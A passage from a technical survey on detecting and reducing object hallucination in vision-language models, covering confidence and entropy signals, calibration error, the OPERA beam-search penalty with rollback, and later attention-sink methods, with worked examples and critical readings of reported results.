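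### Entropy and calibration error

Token probability describes only the token that the model emits. Entropy describes how evenly the model spreads its probability over all candidates:

H = −Σ p(y) · ln p(y)

For "A dog sleeps on the", the model gave "couch" 55%, "bed" 33% and "rug" 12%. The entropy is 0.33 + 0.37 + 0.25 = 0.95. If the probabilities were 96%, 3% and 1%, the entropy would be 0.19, and three equal probabilities would give the maximum of 1.10.

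Low entropy means that the model strongly favors a few tokens, which may still be wrong. High entropy can come from a choice between synonyms rather than doubt about the image. If the model splits the 55% equally between "couch" and "sofa", the entropy rises to 1.33 and greedy decoding now writes "bed", even though the two words for the same piece of furniture still total 55%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

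ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × | accuracy − average confidence |

| Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 40 | 65% | 26 | 65% | 0 points |

The ECE here is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points. The model is overconfident in the first group, but ECE would be the same if it were underconfident there by 15 points. A model that reported 74% confidence for all 100 answers would have an ECE of zero, because 74 of them are correct, but its confidence would not distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones.

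Expected calibration error (ECE) suits yes/no answers better than captions. When a model is asked whether an image contains a cup, the probability of "yes" can be read as the chance that the cup is there. In a caption, the probability of "cup" is the chance that this word comes next, which also depends on how likely the model is to mention the table instead or to write "mug".

Detection studies therefore mostly use AUROC, the share of pairs in which a detector ranks the hallucinated word as more suspicious than the correct one. A model can do well on AUROC even if its probabilities are badly scaled. Wang and Lai asked models about each object and measured the probability of "yes". On COCO, these probabilities had an AUROC of 93% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 96% for Qwen3-VL-8B. But to reject the 35% of objects with the lowest probabilities, they had to set the threshold at 0.75 for LLaVA and at 0.9999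 for Qwen. A penalty that starts at a fixed probability would act very differently on these two models.

### Whether hallucinated words are confident or uncertain

On average, models are less confident in hallucinated words than in correct ones. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* measured this on captions for 5,000 COCO images, using only the first mention of each object. The table shows the AUROC in percent when the detector treats low token probability, high entropy or a late position in the caption as suspicious:

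| Model | Token probability | Entropy | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.4 | 73.4 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.2 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 81.1 | 82.5 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.5 | 68.5 | 73.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | 64.3 | 65.8 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.4 | 67.3 | 72.2 |
| Average | 70.3 | 71.9 | 79.7 |

An AUROC of 70% means that when a hallucinated word is paired with a correct one, the hallucinated word has the higher probability in three out of ten pairs. In all six models, the number of tokens before a word was a better predictor of hallucination than either measure of confidence.

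Lai, Lu and colleagues (2026) also used 5,000 COCO images in *Instruction Lens Score* and got lower figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B, at 65.2% for token probability and 63.3% for entropy. Their figures for Qwen3-VL-8B, 64.1% and 66.2%, are closer to those in the table. On CLEVR, a set of questions about colors, materials and positions, both measures were near chance for LLaVA-1.5-7B, at 50.6% and 51.9%. So the modest link between uncertainty and false objects may not extend to attributes and relations.

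Some hallucinations are easier to spot by low confidence than others. The study behind the table gave LLaVA-1.5-13B its finished captions with a blank gray image and classed a hallucination as language-based if the model still predicted the hallucinated word. On these words, every detector that used the model's internal states or attention beat token probability and entropy by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC, a score from 0 to 1 that is more sensitive than AUROC to how well a detector finds the rarer class. On hallucinations that changed with the image, token probability and entropy did about as well as the other detectors. This fits the idea that a strong language prior produces errors that look confident.

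The text already in a caption also affects the model's confidence in the next words. When the researchers deleted the sentences before an object's name, the model gave the name a lower probability. Earlier text seems to make later words more predictable, whether or not they match the image. Hallucinations are more common late in a caption, so this effect partly hides them from a detector that looks for low probability.

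Confidence can also vary within a single hallucination. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) examined hallucinated passages, typically six to eight tokens long, from four text-only models. Entropy identified the first token of a passage with an AUROC of nearly 80%, but it was barely better than chance on the rest. Once a model has written the first false token, the others are easier to predict. Something similar probably happens in multimodal models, since object names often consist of several tokens. Both studies of image captions score only the first token of each name, so they omit the tokens for which confidence is likely to be least informative.

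A hallucinated object can remain more probable than a real one even when the model has the image. *Revisit What You See* (2025) compared the probabilities of real and hallucinated objects with and without the image. Across 35,116 token positions, adding the image shifted probability significantly toward the real objects. At the 190 positions where the model wrote a hallucinated object, there was no significant shift, and the hallucinated objects remained more probable.

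### Doubt before the final layer

In *Overthinking Causes Hallucination*, Shoby, Huy and colleagues (2026) argue against detectors that rely on final-layer entropy. In LLaVA-1.5, Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL, the entropies of real and hallucinated objects overlapped heavily. In one example, a caption described a man in a field at night holding a "bat" that was not there. The final-layer entropy was 0.299, which with only two candidates would be a split of about 91% to 9%. Other hallucinated words in their examples had higher entropy, indicating less certainty, at 1.406 for "scissors" and 1.526 for "chair".

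They then used the logit lens to see which word each layer favored. Before settling on "bat", the model had favored "rod", "throwing" and "baseball" in earlier layers. Shoby and colleagues call such changes of mind overthinking and measure them with a score:

overthinking score = (different top words across layers / number of layers) × average entropy of the layers

In a model with 32 layers whose entropies average 4, the score is 3/32 × 4 = 0.375 if three different words each rank first in at least one layer, and 16/32 × 4 = 2 if 16 words do. The method still uses entropy, but from every layer.

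A detector trained on this score, along with the entropy and attention of each layer, reached an AUROC of 89.7% on LLaVA-1.5. A version that used features from only the last layer reached 83.8%, so that layer is still informative by itself. MetaToken, an earlier detector that uses final-layer entropy among other features, reached 89.0%. The gap was larger on Gemma-3, where the best version of the new detector scored 85.6% and the best version of MetaToken scored 78.4%. The comparison does not include token position, which performed very well in the table above.

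The evidence does not fully support the paper's title. In 64% of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations and 85% of Qwen3-VL's, the false word was closely related in meaning to words from earlier layers, and Shoby and colleagues conclude that those earlier words caused the errors. But correct words were about as closely related to words from earlier layers, with an average similarity in LLaVA-1.5 of 41.6%, compared with 40.6% for hallucinated words. Removing the related words from the middle layers and counting hallucinations again would test the claim directly.

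### The same answer with different confidence

Greedy decoding produces the same "No" whether its probability is 51% or 99%, so a model's confidence can change while its answer stays the same. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They changed each pixel of an image by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range, and found changes that lowered the model's confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones while leaving the whole answer identical.

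They attacked seven measures of confidence, including token probability and classifiers trained on the model's internal states, in four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. On unaltered images from three sets of questions, the median AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 72% and 83%. After the attack it was 9% or lower in every combination of model and question set, so the models were usually more confident when they were wrong. An attacker who does not know the right answers can do less damage. Lowering high confidence and raising low confidence, which doesn't require knowing them, reduced the AUROC of two measures to between 26% and 46%.

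When Khanmohammadi and colleagues required the full set of next-token probabilities to stay close to the original, 62% of the effect remained, so it does not come only from changes among the runner-up tokens. Because the images were altered on purpose, these results do not measure how often ordinary photographs produce misleading confidence. But they show that a model can give the same answer with different levels of confidence, so a penalty triggered by confidence alone could treat that answer differently for two images that look alike.

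### Why probability alone is a poor target

The simplest penalty would lower the logit of any token with a high probability. In the dog example, "couch" has a logit of 2.0 and "bed" has 1.5. Subtracting 1 from the logit of "couch" makes the model write "bed", which is false. The penalty doesn't take the picture into account, so it replaces a correct top token as easily as a false one.

Most favorites are correct. In the six models in the table above, only 15% to 26% of first mentions were hallucinated. Zohrabi and colleagues point out that a detector that called every object correct would be right more than 84% of the time on their data. And since hallucinated words tend to have lower probabilities, they are even rarer among the confident words. The following invented figures show the effect for 1,000 object words:

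| Words selected | Correct | Hallucinated | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Probability above 90% | 480 | 80 | 86% |
| Probability above 90% and little support from the image | 48 | 56 | 46% |

Penalizing high probability would affect six correct words for every hallucinated one. Penalizing low probability would affect 320 correct and 120 hallucinated words but miss the 80 confident hallucinations. Adding a signal from the image spares nine-tenths of the confident correct words and still catches most of the confident hallucinations.

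Penalizing high-probability tokens is easier to justify for object names than for other tokens. Articles, word endings and the second halves of fixed phrases often have probabilities near 100%, and penalizing them would damage the grammar without removing any false objects. The problem also grows as models improve, because more of the words that an untargeted penalty affects are correct. Lai and colleagues found that 22.3% of the object words from LLaVA-1.5-7B were hallucinated, but only 6.7% of those from a version trained further on AI feedback.

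An overconfident token is best defined as one that the model gives a high probability but the image does not support. Training methods that penalize confidence in wrong answers use known answers to determine whether a token is unsupported, while a penalty applied during decoding has to rely on an estimate.

### Signals from the image and their faults

One estimate of visual confidence comes from the image tokens. The logit lens can show how strongly each image token suggests a word such as "bag", and the highest of these values is the estimate. But it can be high for objects that are not in the image. Lai and colleagues show a photograph of skiers in which some image tokens strongly suggest a bag that isn't there. LLaVA-1.5 made the same kind of error when it represented papayas as apples and oranges. If the model has misread the image, checking a word against the image tokens will confirm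 the mistake, because the tokens contain the same misreading.

The tokens of the user's prompt can be used to check the visual confidence computed from the image tokens. Prompt tokens draw on the whole image through attention, and they usually give hallucinated objects a low probability. The method takes the highest probability that any prompt token gives to the object's name and multiplies it by the visual confidence. If "bag" scores 0.8 on the image tokens but 0.1 on the prompt tokens, the product is 0.08, while "ski" with 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.30. Compared with visual confidence alone, the product raised AUROC from 73.5% to 83.9% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 67.7% to 78.8% on Qwen3-VL-8B. A correct word can still get a low score if the prompt tokens encode the object under a synonym.

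Like visual confidence, attention to the image can be strong even when the token is wrong. In one example from Shoby and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 attended strongly to a book while writing "laptop".

Another option is to change the image and see whether the token's probability changes. *OmniConfess* (2026) keeps the written answer fixed and compares each token's log-probability under the full and the altered input, so that differences in wording cannot affect the comparison. Suppose "couch" falls from 80% to 20% without the image and "cup" falls only from 80% to 75%. The log-probabilities fall by 1.39 and 0.06, which suggests that "cup" came mostly from the text.

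Such a comparison can also flag correct words. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) found that in 5,000 captions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, hallucinated objects depended significantly less on the image than real ones on average, though position could explain part of the difference, as it did for attention. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) found that for most objects, both real and hallucinated, the predictions did not change with the image. In a phrase that began with the token "N" and ended with "console", only those two tokens depended on the image, because the tokens between them usually occur together.

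Combining signals helps because each misses different errors. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, a classifier for LLaVA-1.5-13B that used token position and five internal signals had an AUPRC of 0.66. Adding token probability and entropy raised it to 0.71. Confidence is a weak detector by itself, but it is useful alongside other evidence.

*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) builds an image signal into a penalty. It gives each candidate a grounding score s between 0 and 1, averaged over the last five tokens, and penalizes only candidates whose score is below 0.3:

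penalty = 2 × exp(−0.1 × sum of the scores so far)

The threshold protects well-supported words, but the penalty weakens as the scores add up. If the scores average 0.5, an unsupported candidate loses 1.21 after 10 tokens but only 0.10 after 60. The penalty weakens on the reasoning that visual evidence accumulates as the caption grows, but hallucinations also become more common as it grows.

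## OPERA: a penalty on over-trusted tokens during beam search

OPERA detects overconfidence from a model's attention rather than its token probabilities. Huang and colleagues released it in November 2023 and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2024. It needs no training and no second model. During beam search, an over-trust penalty lowers the score of candidate words when the model's attention concentrates heavily on one earlier token of the caption. If this pattern persists, OPERA rolls back, deleting the recent text and trying another continuation. Researchers developing later methods that act on attention patterns often build on OPERA's starting observation or dispute it.

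### Columns in the attention map

An attention map is a grid of attention weights. Each row holds the weights that one token gives to the tokens before it, and each column holds the weights that one token receives from the tokens after it. In the maps of generated captions, Huang and colleagues noticed columns in which one token received heavy weight from nearly every token after it. These tokens were often full stops or quotation marks, which carry little information of their own. Many hallucinations began within ten tokens after them.

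Huang and colleagues think such a full stop works as a summary token, which collects information from the text before it and passes it to the text after it. They connect this to the "anchors" that *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) describes in text-only models. That paper studied prompts with a few solved examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative". In the early layers, the label words gathered information from their examples, and in the deep layers the model used that information from the labels to make its prediction.

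Anchors are therefore a normal part of how language models work. Huang and colleagues argue that they cause problems in MLLMs because the image tokens come at the start of the sequence. As the caption grows, new words get more of their information about the image through anchors, and a single token cannot hold everything the image contains. The model then relies on its language prior, for example by adding cars that aren't in the image after a sentence that mentions a road.

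The evidence linking anchors to hallucination is weak. The first version of the OPERA paper states that hallucinations and the column pattern occurred together 80% to 95% of the time, but the later version omits this figure. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the pattern occurs with correct words. For example, if sentences are 15 tokens long, two-thirds of all tokens come within ten tokens after a full stop.

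A newer figure has the same problem. *SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) reports that 88.4% of hallucination errors came within five tokens after an attention sink, counting punctuation and words like "and" as sinks. Suppose a caption's second sentence is "A dog sleeps on a gray couch, and a closed book lies on its left." Even if the sentence is correct, 11 of its 15 words, including "dog" and "book", come within five tokens after a full stop, a comma or "and".

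Huang and colleagues also split the captions of 5,000 COCO images at the summary tokens and calculated CHAIR for each piece. Pieces with more summary tokens before them had higher scores. But these pieces also came later in the caption, where hallucinations are more common anyway, as Zohrabi and colleagues found. A later paper on the TAME method argues that penalizing anchor tokens is unnecessary.

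In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where words for objects attend most to the image. They found no systematic difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects, which is further evidence against the idea that hallucinated words attend less to the image.

### The over-trust score

To turn the column pattern into a number, OPERA first cuts a window out of the attention map. The window covers only the most recent tokens of the caption, without the image or the prompt. For each pair of tokens, OPERA keeps the largest weight from any attention head and renormalizes the results. It then multiplies every weight by a scale factor σ, which is 50 by default, and multiplies the scaled weights down each column. The largest product is the over-trust score:

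score = maxⱼ ∏ᵢ (σ × weight(i, j))

For column j, the product runs from token j to the newest token. Suppose one column contains the weights 0.04, 0.05 and 0.03. Scaling turns them into 2, 2.5 and 1.5, and their product is 7.5. Another column with weights of 0.01, 0.015 and 0.01 gives 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.19. If no other column has a larger product, the over-trust score is 7.5.

The scale factor σ sets the threshold between strong and weak attention. With σ at 50, weights above 0.02 increase the product and weights below that reduce it. A single weak weight can greatly reduce a column's product. If the third weight in the first column were 0.002 instead of 0.03, the product would fall from 7.5 to 0.5.

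The score contains no direct information about the image because the window leaves out the image tokens. A word that attends strongly to the last full stop can get a high score even if it also attends to the correct part of the photograph. OPERA therefore uses a pattern in the text alone to estimate whether a word lacks visual support.

### A separate penalty for each candidate

OPERA subtracts the over-trust score from the candidate's logit, after multiplying it by a penalty weight α, which is 1 by default:

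new logit = logit − α × score

Only the five most probable tokens in each beam are candidates. This prevents the penalty from promoting a word that makes no sense in the sentence.

The penalty has to differ between candidates, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In the earlier example, "couch", "bed" and "rug" had logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. Subtracting 1 from all three gives 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, and the probabilities are still 55%, 33% and 12%. The score therefore includes each candidate's own attention row.

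Suppose a caption reads "A dog sleeps on the couch. A" and the candidates are "cup", with a logit of 2.0, and "book", with a logit of 1.5. The photograph shows a book but no cup. In the column of the full stop, the first two weights are 0.04, from the full stop itself, and 0.05, from "A". The third comes from the candidate:

| Candidate | Logit | Weight on the full stop | Score | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
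| cup | 2.0 | 0.03 | 2 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 7.5 | −5.5 |
| book | 1.5 | 0.01 | 2 × 2.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | −1.0 |

Before the penalty, "cup" has a probability of 62% and "book" 38%. Afterwards, "book" has 99%. The correction works here only because "cup" depends more on the full stop than "book" does. If the two weights were swapped, the penalty would make the model more likely to write "cup".

This design takes much more computation than ordinary beam search. The attention row for "cup" does not exist until the model has processed "cup" as input, so the program has to run the model on every candidate before it can choose one. With five beams and five candidates each, the model processes 25 candidates per step, compared with five sequences in ordinary beam search.

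Measurements of the slowdown vary. *ONLY* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 takes 24.7 seconds per answer with OPERA and 3.5 seconds with regular decoding, and that OPERA uses 1.5 times as much memory. *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found OPERA about ten times slower per token than the baseline. In *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026), OPERA took 464 milliseconds per token, compared with 30 for normal decoding. Its standard deviation was 385 milliseconds, perhaps because rollbacks happen in only some captions.

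### Rolling back to the anchor

A column becomes visible only after several tokens have attended to the same anchor, and by then the caption may already contain a false object. Beam search partly compensates for this delay because a caption that keeps receiving penalties can lose to another beam. But sometimes every candidate relies on the same anchor. The penalty then lowers all their scores by about the same amount and does little to change their ranking, so Huang and colleagues added the rollback.

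At each step, OPERA records which column had the largest product. If the same column has the largest product at least 15 times among the recent tokens, OPERA treats its token as the anchor. It then deletes everything after the anchor and picks a different next token from the remaining candidates. Huang and colleagues count these repeats rather than set a threshold for the score because the size of the score varies between models.

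For example, suppose the 40th token of a caption is a full stop and the next sentence begins with "There". If the full stop's column scores highest 15 times, OPERA cuts the caption back to 40 tokens and continues with something other than "There". To avoid looping forever, OPERA never rolls back to an earlier position than it did the previous time, and after five rollbacks to the same token, it steps back one token further.

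The rollback forbids only the first token of the deleted text. A model that wrote "There is a cup" could start again with "A cup" and repeat the false object. The deletion also removes any correct words after the anchor, which the model then has to generate again.

The supplement to the OPERA paper shows that the method can stop repetition. MiniGPT-4 described an oven with its door open and then kept repeating the same sentences. The attention map of the repeated text had columns at regular intervals. With OPERA, the model wrote a single sentence about the oven and stopped.

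### Results on captions

Huang and colleagues tested four models with 7 billion parameters on 500 COCO images, with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." They set the limit at either 512 or 64 new tokens. These are the CHAIR-S scores, where lower is better:

| Model | Token limit | Greedy | Beam search | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 512 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 46.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 512 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 26.2 |
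| LLaVA-1.5 | 512 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 44.6 |
| Shikra | 512 | 55.8 | 50.4 | 36.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 30.0 | 21.4 | 16.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64 | 24.2 | 23.6 | 22.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64 | 20.6 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| Shikra | 64 | 22.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 |

OPERA has the lowest CHAIR-S in every row, but the size of the gain depends on the model and the baseline. On Shikra with long captions, 279 captions contained a false object with greedy decoding and 181 with OPERA. On LLaVA-1.5, the corresponding counts were 225 and 223.

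Ordinary beam search with five beams is a fairer baseline than greedy decoding for judging the penalty and the rollback, because OPERA is built on it. With long captions from LLaVA-1.5, beam search did worse than greedy decoding, so most of OPERA's gain over beam search only made up for that loss. In a separate test, Wang and Lai also found that switching LLaVA-1.5-7B from greedy decoding to beam search raised CHAIR-S from 50.0 to 53.8. With short captions from InstructBLIP, beam search alone accounts for 8.6 points of the 13.4-point difference between greedy decoding and OPERA.

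CHAIR-I improved less consistently. For long captions, it fell on LLaVA-1.5 from 13.9 with beam search to 12.8 with OPERA, but stayed at 9.5 on MiniGPT-4. For short captions, it rose on MiniGPT-4 from 7.8 to 8.2.

Compared with beam search, OPERA lowered CHAIR-S by a larger percentage in short captions than in long ones on three of four models. This is the opposite of what we would expect if summary tokens cause more damage as they pile up. The reduction fell from 24% at the 64-token limit to 9% at the 512-token limit on LLaVA-1.5, from 22% to 17% on InstructBLIP, and from 30% to 28% on Shikra. It rose only on MiniGPT-4, from 4% to 14%.

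CHAIR covers only objects, so Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare each caption sentence with detailed human descriptions of regions in the image. OPERA reduced the share of hallucinated sentences, by about 30% in one comparison with greedy decoding. The captions also became slightly shorter, which they attribute to the loss of hallucinated content. On LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4 rated grammar and fluency almost the same for OPERA as for beam search.

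In one pair of captions, LLaVA-1.5 described a blue bowl of bananas, nuts and oatmeal. With beam search, it went on to mention a bottle, a cup and a book on the table, whereas with OPERA it wrote more about the bananas and the other ingredients.

### Yes/no questions

The gains on POPE are mostly small. The table shows the F1 score averaged over the three splits:

| Model | Greedy | Beam search | OPERA |
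|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 80.0 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.5 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 85.4 |
| Shikra | 81.1 | 82.5 | 82.7 |

Most of the improvement over greedy decoding comes from beam search. Huang and colleagues explain that POPE answers are too short for the column pattern to develop. When an answer starts with "Yes" or "No", the caption window contains no earlier tokens, so the model outputs its answer before there is any anchor to penalize. The three-point gain on MiniGPT-4 therefore probably has another source, such as longer answers that contain the yes or no only after some text.

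In the results that Huang and colleagues published with their code, LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA answered "yes" to 59.7% of the questions on the adversarial split, although only half of the objects were present. Its precision and recall imply that it said "yes" to about 31% of the absent objects. In *Attention to details, logits to truth* (2026), OPERA scored lower than plain beam search on both POPE averages (84.2 compared with 85.1, and 83.6 compared with 85.6).

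### Why the penalty weight hardly matters

Huang and colleagues tested the penalty and the rollback separately and then together with different penalty weights. All of these CHAIR-S scores are for the 512-token limit:

| Setting | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 55.6 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Rollback only | 50.0 | 27.3 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| Penalty only, α = 1 | 48.2 | 27.4 | 45.2 | 41.8 |
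| Both, α = 0.1 | 47.6 | 26.6 | 46.4 | 40.2 |
| Both, α = 0.5 | 46.2 | 27.6 | 46.4 | 35.6 |
| Both, α = 1 (default) | 46.4 | 26.2 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| Both, α = 5 | 46.0 | 27.2 | 47.6 | 39.2 |
| Both, α = 10 | 45.4 | 26.4 | 46.4 | 35.4 |

Each component helps by itself. The penalty contributes more than the rollback on three models and about the same on MiniGPT-4. These results do not show that the method works because of the column pattern, since any method that forces beam search to try other continuations might remove some false objects. Rolling back to randomly chosen full stops at the same rate would test this.

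Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 changes CHAIR-S by no more than five points on any model, and in no consistent direction. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. A more specific reason may be that the score is a product, so the penalty tends to be either negligible or decisive across this range of weights. This explanation is inferred from the formula, and they did not test it.

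If all ten weights in a column are 0.01, scaling each by 50 gives a product of 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001. Even with α at 10, the penalty is only 0.01, which is negligible. If all ten are 0.04, the product is 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024. A rival candidate that differs only in its last weight, 0.03 instead of 0.04, gets 768. With α at 0.1, their penalties differ by about 26 logits, so the rival wins unless the first candidate's logit was higher by more than that before the penalty. Once the rival wins, increasing α cannot change the order again. The choice of α matters only when the products lie between these extremes.

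Two other design features support the same conclusion. The penalty can only reorder the top five candidates, so even a huge penalty has a limited effect, and the rollback does not use α.

If this explanation is right, the method should be more sensitive to the scale factor σ, which determines what counts as strong attention. This holds on Shikra, where CHAIR-S fell from 45.4 to 33.8 as Huang and colleagues raised σ from 40 to 60. On the other three models, changing σ over the same range moved the score by less than four points. A larger σ also favors longer columns, so it may trigger more rollbacks.

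On LLaVA-1.5, there is little evidence that the penalty adds anything to the rollback. The rollback alone scored 46.4, and so did the full method with α at 0.1, 0.5 and 10. The score was worse at 5 and better only at the default of 1. The default's advantage is nine captions out of 500, which could easily be chance.

The number of candidates per beam matters more. With two candidates, LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR-S of 41.2, better than the 44.6 with the default of five. With eight, it scored 49.0, about the same as plain beam search. Shikra showed the opposite trend, scoring 43.0 with two candidates and 33.3 with eight. The default settings have exactly the same scores here as in the main results, so Huang and colleagues apparently compared settings on the final test images. That tends to make the chosen setting look slightly better than it is.

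The published code also offers a faster setting with one candidate per beam and a rollback threshold of 25. The penalty cannot reorder a single candidate within a beam, so this setting must depend on comparisons between beams and on the rollback.

### Later tests

Other researchers have since run OPERA as a baseline for their own methods. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, reran every method with the same prompt and the same 500 COCO images. Wang, Yang and colleagues also used 500 COCO images. Both papers report CHAIR-S:

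| Source | Model | Greedy | Beam search | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 47.4 | 47.8 | 45.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen-VL-Chat | 39.6 | 43.6 | 39.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-VL-Chat | 25.8 | 27.0 | 24.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.8 | 50.0 | 42.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.8 | 48.2 | 42.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Shikra-7B | 58.4 | 59.7 | 38.1 |
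| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.4 | 30.8 | 28.0 |

On Shikra, OPERA gained about 20 points over greedy decoding in both the original test and the later one. On LLaVA-1.5, it gained 0.4, 2.2 and 6.9 points in the three tests. It only matched greedy decoding on Qwen-VL-Chat, and it gained 3.4 points on Qwen2-VL-7B, the newest model in the table.

Part of OPERA's improvement may come from naming fewer objects. Wang and colleagues also ran AMBER, which measures what share of the objects in an image the description covers. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, OPERA reduced the share of descriptions with any hallucination from 32.0% with greedy decoding to 28.3%. Coverage also fell, from 51.0% to 47.3%, while the rate of hallucinated objects hardly changed, from 6.9% to 6.8%. On Shikra, the rate of hallucinated objects fell from 10.6% to 8.2% with almost no loss of coverage, so naming fewer objects does not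 explain the gain on that model.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that OPERA cannot correct every kind of error. If the model's association between roads and cars is too strong, the rollback may find no good alternative among the candidates. OPERA is also less effective when the model misreads the image because the resolution is low or two objects have similar shapes or colors.

Misread image regions may be the more common cause of false objects, at least in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Wang and colleagues masked the image regions that received the most attention when the model named a false object, then generated the caption again. The false object disappeared about twice as often as it persisted. They attribute the objects that disappeared to ambiguous image regions and those that persisted to expectations from context. The proportion is approximate, since masking could alter a caption for other reasons.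 But if most false objects in LLaVA-1.5 start with a misread region, a penalty on attention between words of the caption would not address their cause, which could help explain the penalty's modest results on that model.

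## Penalties applied inside the attention computation

OPERA lowers the logits of words that depend heavily on one earlier token, but it does this after the model finishes its computation, so the model's internal state stays the same. If the final vector already produces a high logit for "cup" when the photograph has no cup, OPERA can only choose a different word. Later methods change the attention weights during the computation, which changes the final vector.

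A method can change an attention head's raw scores, its weights or the values it mixes, and a change in one layer affects every later layer. This works with greedy decoding and needs no second pass, but it is less selective than OPERA, which can penalize "cup" more than "book" because it computes an attention row for each candidate token. Inside a layer there are no candidates yet, so the same change affects "cup", "book" and "the". The change reduces hallucination only if it moves the head's output vector toward what the image shows.

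*DOPRA* (Wei and Zhang, 2024) still penalizes logits, as OPERA does, and keeps OPERA's rollback and default settings. However, it takes the attention map from layer 12 instead of the last layer, because the columns of heavy attention already appear there. On LLaVA-1.5 with five beams, CHAIR-S was 42.4 with DOPRA and 44.6 with OPERA. With one to four beams, the two methods never differed by more than 0.2 points, and both did worse than greedy decoding. On MiniGPT-4, DOPRA led by 7.6 to 9.0 points with up to three beams but by only 0.4 with five. If layer 12 simply provided a better attention map, DOPRA's advantage should not depend so much on the number of beams. Wei and Zhang call DOPRA a temporary solution and suspect that the root cause of hallucination is information lost in the vision encoder.

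### Attention sinks

Methods that change attention directly have to account for attention sinks, which are uninformative tokens that receive heavy attention weight. In text models, these are often the first token of the sequence or a punctuation mark. Sinks are useful because a head's attention weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant, and weight placed on a sink has little effect on the head's output.

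Image tokens can be sinks too. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that LLaVA-1.5 attended strongly to the same few patches, mostly background, whether the word was "knife" or "cup". The vectors for these patches had extreme values in the same dimensions as the vector for the first text token, a known sink. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are dimensions 1415 and 2533. Kang and colleagues divide the larger of the two values by the vector's root mean square and count a token as a sink if the result is at least 20.

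When they blocked the text tokens from attending to these image sinks, performance hardly changed, but blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a large drop. They concluded that the model could use the surplus weight on sinks for the rest of the image. Their method, which they call VAR and other papers call VisSink, takes 60% of the weight from every sink, including text sinks, and distributes it among the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

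Suppose a head gives 50% of its weight to the first text token, 20% to an image sink, 15% to a patch of the couch, 5% to a patch of the dog and 10% to other words. VisSink moves 30 percentage points from the first text token and 12 from the image sink to the two patches. The couch patch rises to 46.5% and the dog patch to 15.5%, so together they have 62% of the weight instead of 20%.

VisSink redistributes attention weight only in heads that already focus on the image. These heads must give at least 20% of their weight to image tokens, and for the hallucination tests at least half of that must go to tokens that aren't sinks. When Kang and colleagues redistributed the weight in every head instead, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried.

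The two experiments are compatible if a sink mainly holds attention weight that doesn't contribute usefully to a head's output. In that case, blocking an image sink does little harm when the weight can go to another sink. Moving the weight to tokens with real content changes the head's output, which adds noise if the head had no useful information to contribute.

VisSink's effect on captions is disputed. Kang and colleagues report that it lowered CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 45.0 to 43.2. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenPenalty*, report that it raised CHAIR-S from 48.0 to 52.4. In their tests it helped with short answers, raising accuracy from 48.5% to 53.8% on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs. They argue that sinks carry context that a model needs for long descriptions, so reassigning the attention they receive damages captions.

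The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In a second table in the same paper, the unmodified model has a CHAIR-S of 51.0, so the gap is only 1.4 points. In that table, VisSink lowers CHAIR-I from 15.2 to 14.5 and raises recall from 75.2% to 79.1%. The captions with VisSink therefore mention more of the objects that are present, and a smaller share of the objects they mention is hallucinated. The failure without head selection is better evidence that models need their sinks.

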